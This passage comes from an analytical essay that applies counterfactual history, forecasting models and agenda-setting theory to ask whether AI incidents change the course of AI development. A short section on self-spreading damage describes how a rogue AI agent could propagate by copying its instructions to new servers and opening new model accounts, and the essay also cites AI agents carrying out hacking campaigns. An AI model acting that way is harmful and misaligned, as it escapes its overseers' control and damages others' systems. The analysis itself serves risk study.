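Even if the antecedent is sound and the consequent follows, later events may bring history back to where it was heading. Lebow calls such developments second-order counterfactuals. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada of 1588 came close to landing an army, which would almost certainly have conquered England. But they also think that Philip III of Spain, a much weaker ruler than his father, would have struggled to hold an overextended empire, and that the English would have thrown the Spanish out fairly soon. The conquest may therefore have left less trace a few decades later, although even a short occupation could have had other lasting effects.

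Levy prefers the term "redirecting counterfactuals" and uses the Vietnam War as an example. In February 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and the United States escalated the war. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later compared Pleikus to streetcars, because if you miss one, another soon comes along. Without Pleiku, another Vietcong attack might have led to escalation, or the Americans might have provoked one because they wanted a reason to escalate. These are different mechanisms, and both apply to AI. Another thief might clone another mayor's voice, or the legislator with the stalled bill might look for a victim willing to testify, even one whose case was old and had gone unnoticed. We can sometimes estimate how often replacements come along from the record of similar incidents.

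People can also foresee an alternative future and act to prevent it. Lebow argued that if the archduke had lived, growing Russian strength would have forced Germany by 1917 to give up its plan for a quick attack on France, and war would have become much less likely. Levy found this forecast so plausible that he thinks German leaders would have made it too, and would probably have started a war before they lost their chance. The dispute is about what German leaders wanted and feared, and historians have evidence about both.

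Second-order counterfactuals are also easy to abuse. Lebow reports a survey of international relations specialists in which those most attached to general theories were the most dismissive of plausible-world counterfactuals and the most likely to argue that events would have returned to the expected course anyway. A claim that something "would have happened regardless" therefore needs the same support as any other counterfactual, including a specific mechanism and a rough estimate of how long the return would take.

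### What detailed stories do to expert judgement

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Lebow and Tetlock tested whether thinking about how the Cuban missile crisis could have gone differently would weaken this bias in a panel of foreign policy experts.

In one experiment, experts judged when some kind of peaceful ending became inevitable and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically the two answers should match, since a peaceful ending becomes certain once the violent ones are ruled out. The experts answered both questions almost side by side in one questionnaire, but still saw substantially more contingency when asked about the violent alternatives.

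Another experiment varied how much detail experts received. One group only judged how inevitable the outcome had been. A second also read about three junctures at which the crisis might have turned out differently. A third read about the same junctures, with three arguments for why each alternative was plausible. The more detail the experts had, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be.

The arithmetic behind such an effect is probably simple. An expert might give violent endings a 10 per cent chance overall, but give each of three routes to violence 5 per cent when asked about them separately, which adds up to 15 if the routes don't overlap. She has learned no new facts, but each route became easier to imagine once someone described it. A related experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) found that people who read about possible later lives of former therapy patients thought those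 lives more likely than a control group did, even when participants knew the stories were invented.

It is hard to say whether the extra detail improved the experts' judgement, because nobody can check the true chance of war in 1962. Lebow sees the detail as a useful correction because it reminds people of an uncertainty they have forgotten, but it can also push a reasonable estimate too high. Anyone judging an AI incident should therefore write down a probability before building the scenario, and then describe the case for "nothing would have changed" in as much detail as the case for "everything would have changed". Otherwise the longer account is likely to seem more convincing.

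### Testing a changed past against forecasts

Tetlock later helped develop a method that replaces the vivid story with numbers. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) wanted to know which American decisions had damaged relations with China. Since nobody can observe alternative histories, they measured how much a change to the past would alter analysts' view of the present and their forecasts.

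They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and sorted the opinions into four schools of thought by how aggressive China's intentions and how strong its capabilities seemed. They then turned the opinions into probabilities. For example, they assigned the school most worried about China 80 per cent confidence that China had become more aggressive, and the least worried school 30 per cent. For each school they estimated the chances of five possible futures, including a Chinese military attack within ten years and Chinese military parity with the United States, which gave 20 forecasts.

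Next they considered four changes to the past: stronger American pressure on Taiwan to prepare its defences, a harder line in a dispute over a shoal in the South China Sea, no American withdrawal from a Pacific trade agreement, and no invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. For each change, they revised each school's beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities, then recalculated the futures using a Bayesian network, a model in which changing one probability updates the others that depend on it. This produced 80 new forecasts.

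Most of the forecasts barely changed, and almost every change was within the original forecast's margin of error. With a better-prepared Taiwan, the most worried school's estimate of the chance that China would lash out fell from 39 to 32 per cent. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by 3 percentage points. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that some famous turning points may be "red herring hinges", events that people blame even though they made little difference.

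The result is weaker evidence about China than it may appear. The researchers estimated the experts' probabilities from interviews and writings, so the small shifts partly reflect how they interpreted other people's opinions. They also chose only four changes, and they call the work a pilot. Even done perfectly, the method would measure what analysts believe, which may be wrong. It is useful because it makes people commit to numbers. Someone who calls a chatbot scandal a turning point for AI regulation should be able to say how likely a given law was before the scandal, how likely it is now, and how likely it would be now if the scandal had never happened. If the last two numbers are nearly equal, the person doesn't think the scandal was a turning point.

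### The historians' objections

Many historians would reject any attempt to judge what would have happened otherwise. E. H. Carr called counterfactuals "parlour games". Levy sums up the complaint that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate freely about what would have followed, and arrange the result to suit their own opinions. Richard Evans, in *Altered Pasts* (2013), pressed the last charge hardest and found wishful thinking throughout the genre. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott objected on principle, calling counterfactual history a complete rejection of history.

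Critics of counterfactuals have plenty of examples. In *The Pity of War*, the historian Niall Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe might have become somewhat like the European Union. Lebow, who defends counterfactuals, found this outlandish because Germany would have had to defeat both France and Russia, organise the continent in ways that benefited other nations, start no more wars in Europe and become liberal. Ferguson, he said, gave no reason to expect any of this.

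One defence of counterfactuals is that historians who avoid stating them still use them implicitly. Carr himself said that the study of history is a study of causes, and causal claims nearly always imply what would have happened without the cause. Lebow points out that Carr blamed Stalin for hijacking the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. Stating a counterfactual explicitly at least lets critics challenge it.

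Evans also defined counterfactuals as changes that lead to a different outcome. Levy thinks this is a mistake, because a careful analysis may find that the outcome would have been the same. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq, as George W. Bush did, if he had won the 2000 presidential election. He studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of the intelligence services, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars dispute this conclusion, but Harvey's study shows that a counterfactual can support the view that large forces matter more than individuals, which is closer to Carr's view.

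The charge that counterfactuals are self-serving speculation is harder to answer. People often have a stake in the result. In AI, a company may want an accident to look trivial, and a campaigner may want the same accident to look decisive. Rules for judging counterfactuals help only if someone applies them to both accounts. Levy proposes testing each counterfactual against its strongest rival, as he did with Lebow's account of 1917. That seems the best protection available, although careful people can still disagree afterwards.

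### A procedure in six steps

The following steps combine the criteria above, using the pension theft as the example. All the probabilities are invented.

1. **State the claim with a date.** Name the change in the trajectory and the period. "Without the theft, the state would have had no law requiring consent for voice cloning within three years" is specific enough. Write down a first estimate of its probability before going further.

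2. **Remove the event as gently as possible.** Say how it fails to happen, and check that this changes nothing else that matters to the outcome. Here the thief's call doesn't connect, and the bill, the legislators and the voice companies stay as they were.

3. **Write out the steps and the principles behind them.** For the law to be missing after three years, the bill has to stay stalled in the current session, no other scandal may revive it, and no other law may impose the same duty. Check that these can all be true together.

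4. **Find evidence for each step and give it a probability.** Vote counts, drafts, lobbying records and the history of similar bills in other states are all relevant. Suppose the bill had a 90 per cent chance of staying stalled, there was then a 50 per cent chance that no new scandal would revive it, and after that an 80 per cent chance that no other law would do the same job. Multiplied together, these give 36 per cent.

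5. **Look for ways back to the original course.** Ask who wanted the law and what they would have done next, and how often similar thefts occur. The 50 per cent figure has to allow for both new thefts and a legislator actively searching for a victim.

6. **Build the strongest rival account and compare.** Someone who thinks voice fraud is very common might put the chance of no new scandal at 20 per cent, which lowers the total to about 14 per cent. Someone who thinks such cases rarely reach legislators might say 90 per cent, which raises it to about 65. On the middle estimate the law would probably have come within three years anyway, so the theft mainly changed its timing. On the highest estimate the state would probably still have had no law, and nearly all of the disagreement comes from how soon another scandal would have arrived.

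## Would a similar outcome have come anyway?

Estimating how soon another scandal would have arrived requires separating triggers from underlying causes. Underlying causes are the conditions that make an outcome possible or likely, such as the stalled bill on cloned voices. A trigger is the event that sets the outcome off once those conditions are in place. If many other events could have triggered the outcome, it was overdetermined, meaning it would have happened even without that particular trigger.

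In a chapter of Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), Lebow uses a house fire to illustrate contingency. Someone leaves a lit candle on a window sill, a draught from a badly sealed window blows the curtain into the flame, and the smoke alarm has a dead battery. An insurance investigator would blame the candle, but a sound window or a charged battery would also have saved the house. Lebow calls the fire highly contingent because removing any one of several causes would have prevented it. With candles on every sill, removing one would have made little difference.

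### Was the First World War coming anyway?

The assassination at Sarajevo is the standard test case. The argument that war was coming anyway rests on the state of Europe before June 1914. The British historian F. H. Hinsley held that without Sarajevo "some other crisis would have precipitated a great war at no distant date". Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and its plan for a quick attack on France would soon stop working because Russia was improving its railways with French money. Levy therefore thinks the chance of war was already quite high when the archduke died, though he does not call it inevitable. The historian Paul Schroeder asked instead what could have kept the peace, and concluded that leaders could hardly have done everything that was needed.

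Lebow replies that three largely separate developments happened to coincide for about two years. Germany feared Russia's growing strength, Austria-Hungary feared Serbia and unrest among its own peoples, and Russia's leaders had resolved not to back down again after a humiliation in 1909. Austria's problem had little to do with Russian railways and became acute after the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Lebow thinks those wars would not have started when they did if Italy had not seized Tripoli from the Ottoman Empire in 1911.

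He also lists six ways the murders changed the situation, and thinks all six were probably necessary for war. Austrian leaders faced a challenge they felt they had to answer with force. Both emperors were shocked and became more open to drastic action. The archduke, the main advocate for peace in Vienna, was dead. The murders may have persuaded the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to accept a risk he had previously refused. They helped him win the support of the Social Democrats, because he could present Germany as a bystander under attack from Russia. They also let him and the Kaiser move towards war in small steps while blaming others.

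Few other provocations would have had all of these effects. The historian Samuel Williamson suggests that if the victim had been the governor of Bosnia, who favoured war, Austria would have responded differently, because the archduke would have lived to argue for restraint. German leaders also could not easily have invented a pretext. In February 1913 the head of their general staff had discouraged Austria from attacking Serbia, arguing that Germans would not support a war that Austria provoked against an enemy that seemed conciliatory.

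If Levy is right that German leaders would have started a war before they lost their chance, their restraint in earlier crises is a poor guide to what they would have done next. He and Lebow disagree mainly about what would have happened between 1914 and 1917. Even if Lebow is right, a world without the trigger might not have been happier. According to The Washington Times (2014), Lebow's later book about a world in which the archduke survives includes one alternative history better than the real one and one worse.

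### How long would a replacement take?

A simple model can put numbers on this disagreement. Suppose that independent incidents able to provoke a response occur at an average rate of λ a year, and that each provokes one with probability p. Incidents that provoke a response then occur at an average rate of λp a year. If one of them had not happened, the average wait for a replacement would be 1/(λp) years.

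The same assumptions give the chance of waiting more than t years for a successful incident. In a very short period of d years, the chance that no successful incident occurs is about 1 − λpd. Multiplying the chances for all the short periods in t years gives e^(−λpt).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose λ = 4 and p = 0.25. A fraud of the right kind then makes the news every three months on average, and one in four leads to a law. Removing the successful fraud delays the law by one year on average. The chance that no replacement comes within six months is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, falling to 37 per cent for one year and 5 per cent for three. Half the waits are shorter than about eight months, but a few long ones pull up the average.

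The formula can also convert a probability into an average wait. The previous section's estimates of the chance that no new scandal would revive the bill within three years were 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which correspond to average waits of about two, four and 28 years. The disagreement is easier to settle when expressed as waits, because anyone can look up how often similar frauds have revived similar bills. Laws also pass without any scandal. If that happens at a rate of b a year, the average delay shrinks to 1/(λp + b).

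A one-year delay deprives people of a year of protection, but the two histories converge once the replacement arrives, unless something hard to reverse happens in the meantime. For example, a company might publish the trained parameters of a voice-cloning model, and no later law could recall the downloaded copies. If such events occur at a rate of μ a year while there is no law, the chance that one comes before the replacement is μ/(μ + λp). With μ = 0.1 and λp = 1, that is about 9 per cent. If only one fraud in twenty leads to a law, so that λp = 0.2, it rises to 33 per cent.

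A deadline has a similar effect. If the bill's supporters will lose their majority in six months, there is a 61 per cent chance that no replacement comes in time. A quick response can also do lasting harm. A badly drafted law passed within weeks of a scandal may stay in force for decades, even though another year of debate would have improved it.

Incidents are often not independent, which can make the delay longer or shorter. If the theft made banks more careful, then without it they would be less careful, and the next theft would come sooner than the formula implies. If the theft made journalists look for similar cases, then without it later thefts would get less coverage. If that lowered p from 0.25 to 0.1, the average delay would be two and a half years instead of one. Incidents with a common cause come in bursts, as when many hospitals run the same faulty model, or as in 2026, when AI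 agents repeatedly broke into outside systems. Removing an early incident from a burst may change almost nothing, because another follows within days, but removing the only one that drew attention could mean waiting for the next burst. Legislators may also act on a third scandal because they remember the first two, in which case removing any of the three could matter.

The rates can also change over time, which is what Lebow and Levy disagree about. Levy names four earlier crises, in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13, that did not lead to a general war. With 1914, that makes five crises and one war in about nine years, or a λp of roughly 0.11 per year. If Germany's opportunity would have closed two and a half years later, the chance that no other crisis would have led to war before then was about 76 per cent, which favours Lebow. But if German anxiety had raised the rate to one crisis a year,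 each with an even chance of leading to war, that chance falls to about 29 per cent, which favours Levy. A rate estimated from a single war is very rough, but the calculation shows that they need to argue about how fast p was rising.

### Can chance redirect institutions?

If underlying causes decided everything, whether an assassination attempt succeeded would make no lasting difference. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Jones and Olken tested this by comparing attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, a design Johnston later applied to insurgent leaders. They collected 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. One failed by chance in November 1939, when a bomb went off in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left.

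Jones and Olken found that countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassination attempt killed an autocrat than after one failed, and the difference lasted at least ten years. The deaths of democratic leaders had no comparable effect. Successful assassinations also tended to intensify existing small conflicts.

This is good evidence that a small accident can change a country's institutions for years. But it compares autocrats who died with those who survived, so part of the gap could come from survivors who became more repressive. If an autocrat's death never made democracy less likely, the average effect implies that it altered the result in only about one case in eight. Autocrats are also unusually hard to replace, so the finding is a better guide to decisions that a few people control than to the AI industry as a whole.

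### Is the path of technology fixed in advance?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. If it is true of AI, most incidents can only change when an outcome comes.

One argument that a similar outcome would have come anyway is that different people often invent the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will take the next step. Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought others would also have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if they had not read about the result and stopped work.

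A list of multiple discoveries cannot show that most discoveries are multiple, because it omits ideas that only one person had or that nobody had. Merton's point about rivals who gave up is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any discovery made by one person could have had a rival who would otherwise have made it.

Chance can affect the outcome even in a clear case of multiple discovery. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. Without Bell, the telephone would probably have arrived at almost the same time, but someone else would have held the patent on which Bell's company built its monopoly. In terms of the five graphs, this would have changed control but not pace.

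The political scientist Allan Dafoe bases determinism on competition instead. A state or company that refuses a technology with large military or economic advantages tends to lose ground to rivals that adopt it, until it copies them or disappears. This can happen even if nobody wants it. Such competition works slowly and on a large scale, so small groups can still choose freely for years, and a society without strong rivals can choose for longer. Choices that make little difference to power or profit may never come under this pressure.

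People can also make a technology seem inevitable. Dotson (2015) examines the social processes that lead citizens to believe they have no choice about certain technologies. If legislators think AI will develop the same way whatever they do, they have little reason to act after an incident, and their inaction will then seem to confirm their belief.

### Critical junctures and path dependence

Many political scientists who study institutions instead see long stable periods alternating with short ones when much more is possible. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) define a critical juncture as a period, short compared with how long its effects last, in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. A juncture for one institution may leave others untouched, so a scandal could make the rules on cloned voices easier to change while safety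 testing in AI companies carries on as before.

A juncture is critical, according to the political scientist Paul Pierson, because path dependence follows it. James Mahoney, who also studies institutions, adds that returning to the starting point gets progressively harder. The economist Brian Arthur explained one mechanism with an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. The more people drive on the left, the safer it is for others to do the same. A few accidents of timing, such as a dog running into the road, can give one side a lead that soon becomes permanent.

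Capoccia and Kelemen object that this story leaves out power. Officials made keeping right the rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Their version is usually more realistic for AI policy, because legislators, regulators and a few large companies knowingly choose the rules.

*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that this literature lacks a theory of causality, so it is hard to know what researchers mean when they call one event a critical juncture for another. Capoccia and Kelemen offer a partial answer by measuring how far a juncture raised the probability of the outcome. They subtract the lowest probability just before or during the juncture from the probability afterwards, then divide by one minus the natural logarithm of the later probability, so the same increase scores higher when the outcome ends up closer to certain. A decision that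 raises the probability from 10 to 60 per cent scores 0.33, and one that raises it from 90 to 95 per cent scores 0.05. They also give more weight to junctures whose effects last a long time compared with the juncture itself.

The formula is meant as an aid to thought, and historians are not expected to calculate scores. It is useful for AI incidents because the probability before the incident includes the chance that something else would have triggered the same outcome. If a law was 90 per cent likely before a scandal, the scandal cannot score highly, however dramatic it was.

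The two views are partly compatible. Determinism is more plausible for the pace and broad direction of AI, because rival companies can replace one another's models. Critical junctures are more plausible for the rules, safety practice and control, because a country has only one legislature, and its members may not return to a subject for years after passing a law.

### What evidence would decide between them for AI?

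The most useful evidence about pace is how long the second developer takes to reach a capability after the first. An incident that stops one company will hardly slow the field if that gap is usually a few months, but it could slow the field a great deal if the gap is several years. When companies hire one another's staff or study one another's products, similar results at the same time are weaker evidence that the outcome would have come anyway, because the second company might have taken much longer alone.

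To judge whether a law would have come anyway, researchers can compare legislatures that had similar bills and similar worries but did not all have a scandal. If they all passed similar laws within a few years, that would suggest the scandals changed only the timing. Lasting differences would suggest a critical juncture. But Capoccia and Kelemen warn that such cases may not be independent, because people in later cases learn from earlier ones. A legislature with no scandal of its own may act because of a neighbour's, which would make the neighbour's scandal look unnecessary even though it caused both laws. Researchers can check for this in committee records, which often show what worried legislators and whose bill they copied.

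If path dependence is at work, the law should also last after public attention fades. Companies that once opposed consent checks may later defend them, because they have paid for the systems and do not want cheaper competitors. In that case, the law has created its own support. If the same companies get it repealed as soon as the newspapers lose interest, it was never hard to reverse.

Records of incidents that nearly changed something are the evidence most likely to be missing. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a juncture can end with the old arrangements restored, and that studying only the cases that produced change introduces selection bias. Estimating p in the replacement formula requires counting those failures. Someone who knows of five scandals that led to laws, but has not counted the 95 that led to nothing, may take p to be close to 1 when it is 0.05, and so expect a replacement in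 about a twentieth of the time it would take.

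## By what routes can local damage alter the course of AI?

Local damage can change the trajectory of AI by at least six routes, and the probability p that an incident provokes a response depends on the route. An incident can lead to a law, persuade developers to work differently, make AI more expensive to sell and insure, or frighten a government into building AI faster. Many small harms can together weaken the institutions that steer the technology, and sometimes the damage keeps growing by itself.

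### Law and regulation

The pension fraud took this route, which the political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984. He built on what organisation theorists call the garbage can model, in which problems, solutions and decision makers move separately and meet partly by chance. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises Kingdon's version as three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should deal with. In the policy stream, experts draft and refine solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood.

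A policy window opens briefly when the three streams meet. Kingdon called the people who bring the streams together policy entrepreneurs. In the pension case, the theft was the problem, the stalled bill was the solution, worried voters changed the politics, and the legislator was the entrepreneur. Without the bill, the theft might have led to only a week of news coverage.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (2018) argues that this idea was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out the narrower definition Birkland proposed in 1997, under which an event must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest future harm to a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody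 can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then often tried to expand or contain the issue. According to Signé, Birkland's work suggests that an event has more influence if the public already cares about the subject, the cause is clear, and organised groups are ready to act.

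Attention does not guarantee a law. Later versions of Kingdon's model separate the window for getting onto the agenda from the window for reaching a decision, when vetoes and party numbers matter more. School shootings in the United States often open the first window but not the second. DeLeo and colleagues explain that in such bitter disputes, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but DeLeo and colleagues report that single events seldom open windows. More often, a window opens after several events have built up experience, including that of neighbouring places.

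DeLeo and colleagues also tested which disease outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 affected mentions of emerging diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of Congress. Of six measures of case numbers, only those for COVID-19 and SARS had a statistically significant effect on both. The measure for swine flu did not, although swine flu killed far more people than SARS, which killed fewer than 800 worldwide. When they wrote, Congress had spent heavily on COVID-19 relief but had passed no law in response that aimed to prevent the next pandemic.

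Signé describes two further obstacles for AI. A 2024 study by Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media leads Congress to pay more attention when people discuss the economy, but not when they discuss ethics. A scandal about lost jobs may therefore be more likely to get Congress's attention than one about dignity. Other researchers call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote problems, supply solutions and fund political support at once. Kingdon's model also doesn't require the new law to be a restriction. A scandal can help pass a bill that protects developers from lawsuits if they follow a short safety checklist, which may speed up releases.

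### Developers changing their own practice

An incident can lead a developer to change its procedures within days, but only if the developer finds the cause and has a reason to pay for a remedy. The developer may add a test, tighten limits on what an agent can do, or delay a release. If rivals copy the change, safety practice shifts across the industry.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence, doubts that AI developers could find the cause of a harmful incident. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable source, a wire that had lost its insulation, near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, the supplement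 argues, developers retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning what went wrong inside. Its example is excessive flattery, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after news reports had linked chatbots to psychosis and suicide.

This complaint is strongest for causes inside the model. Many AI incidents also have causes outside it, such as an agent with unnecessary permissions, and engineers can find and remove those with ordinary methods.

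Competition is a second weak point. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how TikTok's success pressed other social media companies to fill their feeds with recommended posts, whatever the harm to society. An AI developer that adds precautions when its competitors don't may similarly lose customers, and may quietly drop the precautions once people stop watching.

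A company can also respond to local harm by building a more capable model. The supplement gives the hypothetical example of a company that explains that a criminal got around its safeguards only because the model was not intelligent enough to notice the trick, so the next model has to be smarter. The explanation might be correct, but building the smarter model would still speed up development.

### Liability, insurance, investors and customers

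An incident can also cost money, through a court award, an insurance claim, a lost contract or a fall in the share price. This affects development only if someone can trace the harm to the product and make the developer or its backers pay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay contrasts transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, it is fairly easy to blame the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and researchers still disagree about them. According to the essay, some AI products will probably resemble vehicles and others social media. It also notes that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, so the same accident can have different financial effects in different periods.

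A single insurance claim can matter a great deal for a new product and very little for an established one. Suppose a system has read 500,000 scans and caused one claim of a million dollars. The simplest estimate of its expected cost is two dollars a scan. A second claim raises that to four dollars, which would put a vendor that earns three dollars a scan before insurance out of business. A system with 100 such claims over 50 million scans also has an expected cost of two dollars a scan, but one more claim adds only two cents. In general, after n claims of equal size, the next one raises the estimate by a fraction 1/n. Insurers also use evidence from similar products, which makes the increase smaller.

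If small vendors leave the market, hospitals may buy AI from the few companies large enough to insure themselves, which would affect who controls AI more than how fast it develops. Financial pressure can also speed up adoption. Once insurers agree on terms for covering AI errors, cautious hospitals and banks may be more willing to buy AI systems.

The route fails when someone other than the product's maker bears the cost. Contracts may make the hospital responsible for errors, and a confidential settlement keeps other buyers from learning about them. If a thief used a freely downloaded model, there may be nobody worth suing. Insurers can also exclude the risk, as Lloyd's did after NotPetya, which leaves the victims to pay and removes much of the pressure on the maker.

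### A security response that speeds development up

Officials who see an incident as an attack, or as proof of what a rival could do, may conclude that their country needs more AI, much as Americans decided they needed more science after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. They may then offer public money, faster procurement, exemptions from rules and closer cooperation between the state and the leading companies. Officials will respond this way only if they see a rival to compete with and believe that better AI is the best defence.

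*Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could then argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. Anthropic made a similar argument after a smaller incident in 2025. It reported that an AI agent had carried out most of a hacking campaign, and defended continued development by saying that the same abilities were crucial for defence.

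That argument has some force. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay points out, defenders can use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses and repair them before attackers find them. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools that test open-source software for faults. Faster development may therefore reduce harm from ordinary criminals. But for anyone who mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control, faster development makes the danger worse.

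The response may also have little to do with the cause. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which *If Anyone Builds It* describes as largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. Similarly, an official who wanted a national AI project before an incident will probably recommend one afterwards. This route rarely begins when there is no adversary, as in the hospital death. Even after an attack, the money may go to software updates and security staff, which would protect most organisations better than a more powerful model.

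### Slow accumulation

Sometimes no single incident changes much, but many of them together do. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, fake material has ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

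The hypothesis requires damaged institutions to repair themselves less well, as a small model shows. Let D be the damage to a society's institutions, in arbitrary units, and suppose that new harms add h units a year. If institutions repair half of the damage each year, D settles at 2h, where repairs equal new harm. Suppose instead that the share they repair starts at 50 per cent and falls by five percentage points for each unit of damage, so that yearly repairs are D(0.5 − 0.05D). With h = 1.2, damage settles at 4 units. Society recovers from a shock that raises D to 5, but not from one that pushes it past 6, because harm then outpaces repair. With h = 1.3, damage never settles, because repairs never exceed 1.25 units a year. The rise from 1.2 to 1.3 would look small in any year's statistics.

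In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He says the same of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. He argues that both show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real people would organise, resist and come into conflict. In the model, such resistance would make the repaired share rise with damage. If it rises by five points per unit, even h = 1.3 leaves damage at only about 2.1 units. Jedlička does not think resistance makes the future safe, because the conflict itself could cause abrupt changes.

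Kasirzadeh raises and answers two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Those connections could carry damage further, but they can also help countries recover. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about systemic harms but think them unlikely to be existential.

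Accumulated local damage can affect the course of AI long before any collapse. A regulator that has lost its experts and the public's trust will struggle to enforce rules on developers, even if the rules have not changed.

The people who should respond may also fail to notice a harm that builds up slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is kind and acceptable, but over months the person may find it harder to consider other explanations. This would be hard to detect because no single answer stands out, the user may already have been withdrawing from people, and testers would have to decide what to measure and for how long. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to study, and note that repeated use can also help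 people. Such a harm does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it does not happen on a particular day.

### Damage that spreads by itself

Damage can also grow by spreading from computer to computer, without persuading anyone. Suppose each computer that a rogue program takes over leads, on average, to R more takeovers. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), which is five when R is 0.8 and twenty when it is 0.95. If R is above 1, the program can keep spreading until it runs out of vulnerable computers or defenders push R down. An AI agent might spread without copying the model it runs on, by copying its instructions and notes to another server and paying for access to the same model through a new account. The company that runs the model could stop it by closing the account, unless the agent used a model that anyone can download.

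Local damage changes the trajectory of AI directly if it gives someone an advantage that others cannot easily remove. For example, thieves who copy a leading model's parameters still have them after the victim repairs its network, although the advantage shrinks as newer models appear. In the extreme case, Kasirzadeh's decisive catastrophe, each gain in computing power makes the next gain easier for a superintelligent system. Spread alone does not give a program or its owner lasting power. After the NotPetya malware spread, companies rebuilt their networks and nobody gained control of them.

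### One attack, two directions

The table shows how four of the routes could push development in opposite directions if criminals used an AI agent to close a large container port for two weeks.

| Route | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Companies need a licence to sell agents that can hack | A national law overrides stricter local ones |
| Developers | Each release needs another month of testing | Companies train stronger models to detect attacks |
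| Money | Insurance for agents becomes more expensive | Investors fund AI security companies |
| Security | The government restricts exports of chips | The government pays for AI defence |

The net effect of an attack on the pace of AI development depends on whether the testing rules it prompts delay the work more than the government money it prompts speeds it up. If a company releases a model every six months, a month of extra testing makes the interval seven months. If government money then speeds up the work by two months, the interval falls to five. Someone who looked only at the testing rule would wrongly conclude that the attack had slowed AI down.

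The attack could speed up AI development at first and slow it later, because a government can often redirect existing security money within weeks, while a licensing law may take years. It could also lead to stricter safety practices even as development speeds up.

### When does a warning shot lead to action?

In 2026, researchers affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. The table summarises how they judged two cases on seven of these. The eighth, response availability, is whether a suitable policy is ready and has well-placed supporters. They left it out of the comparison because it depends little on the type of event.

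| Criterion | Meaning | Pandemic made with AI | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible | Plausible, since such attacks already happen without AI |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful, because the crisis could absorb all attention | Probably |
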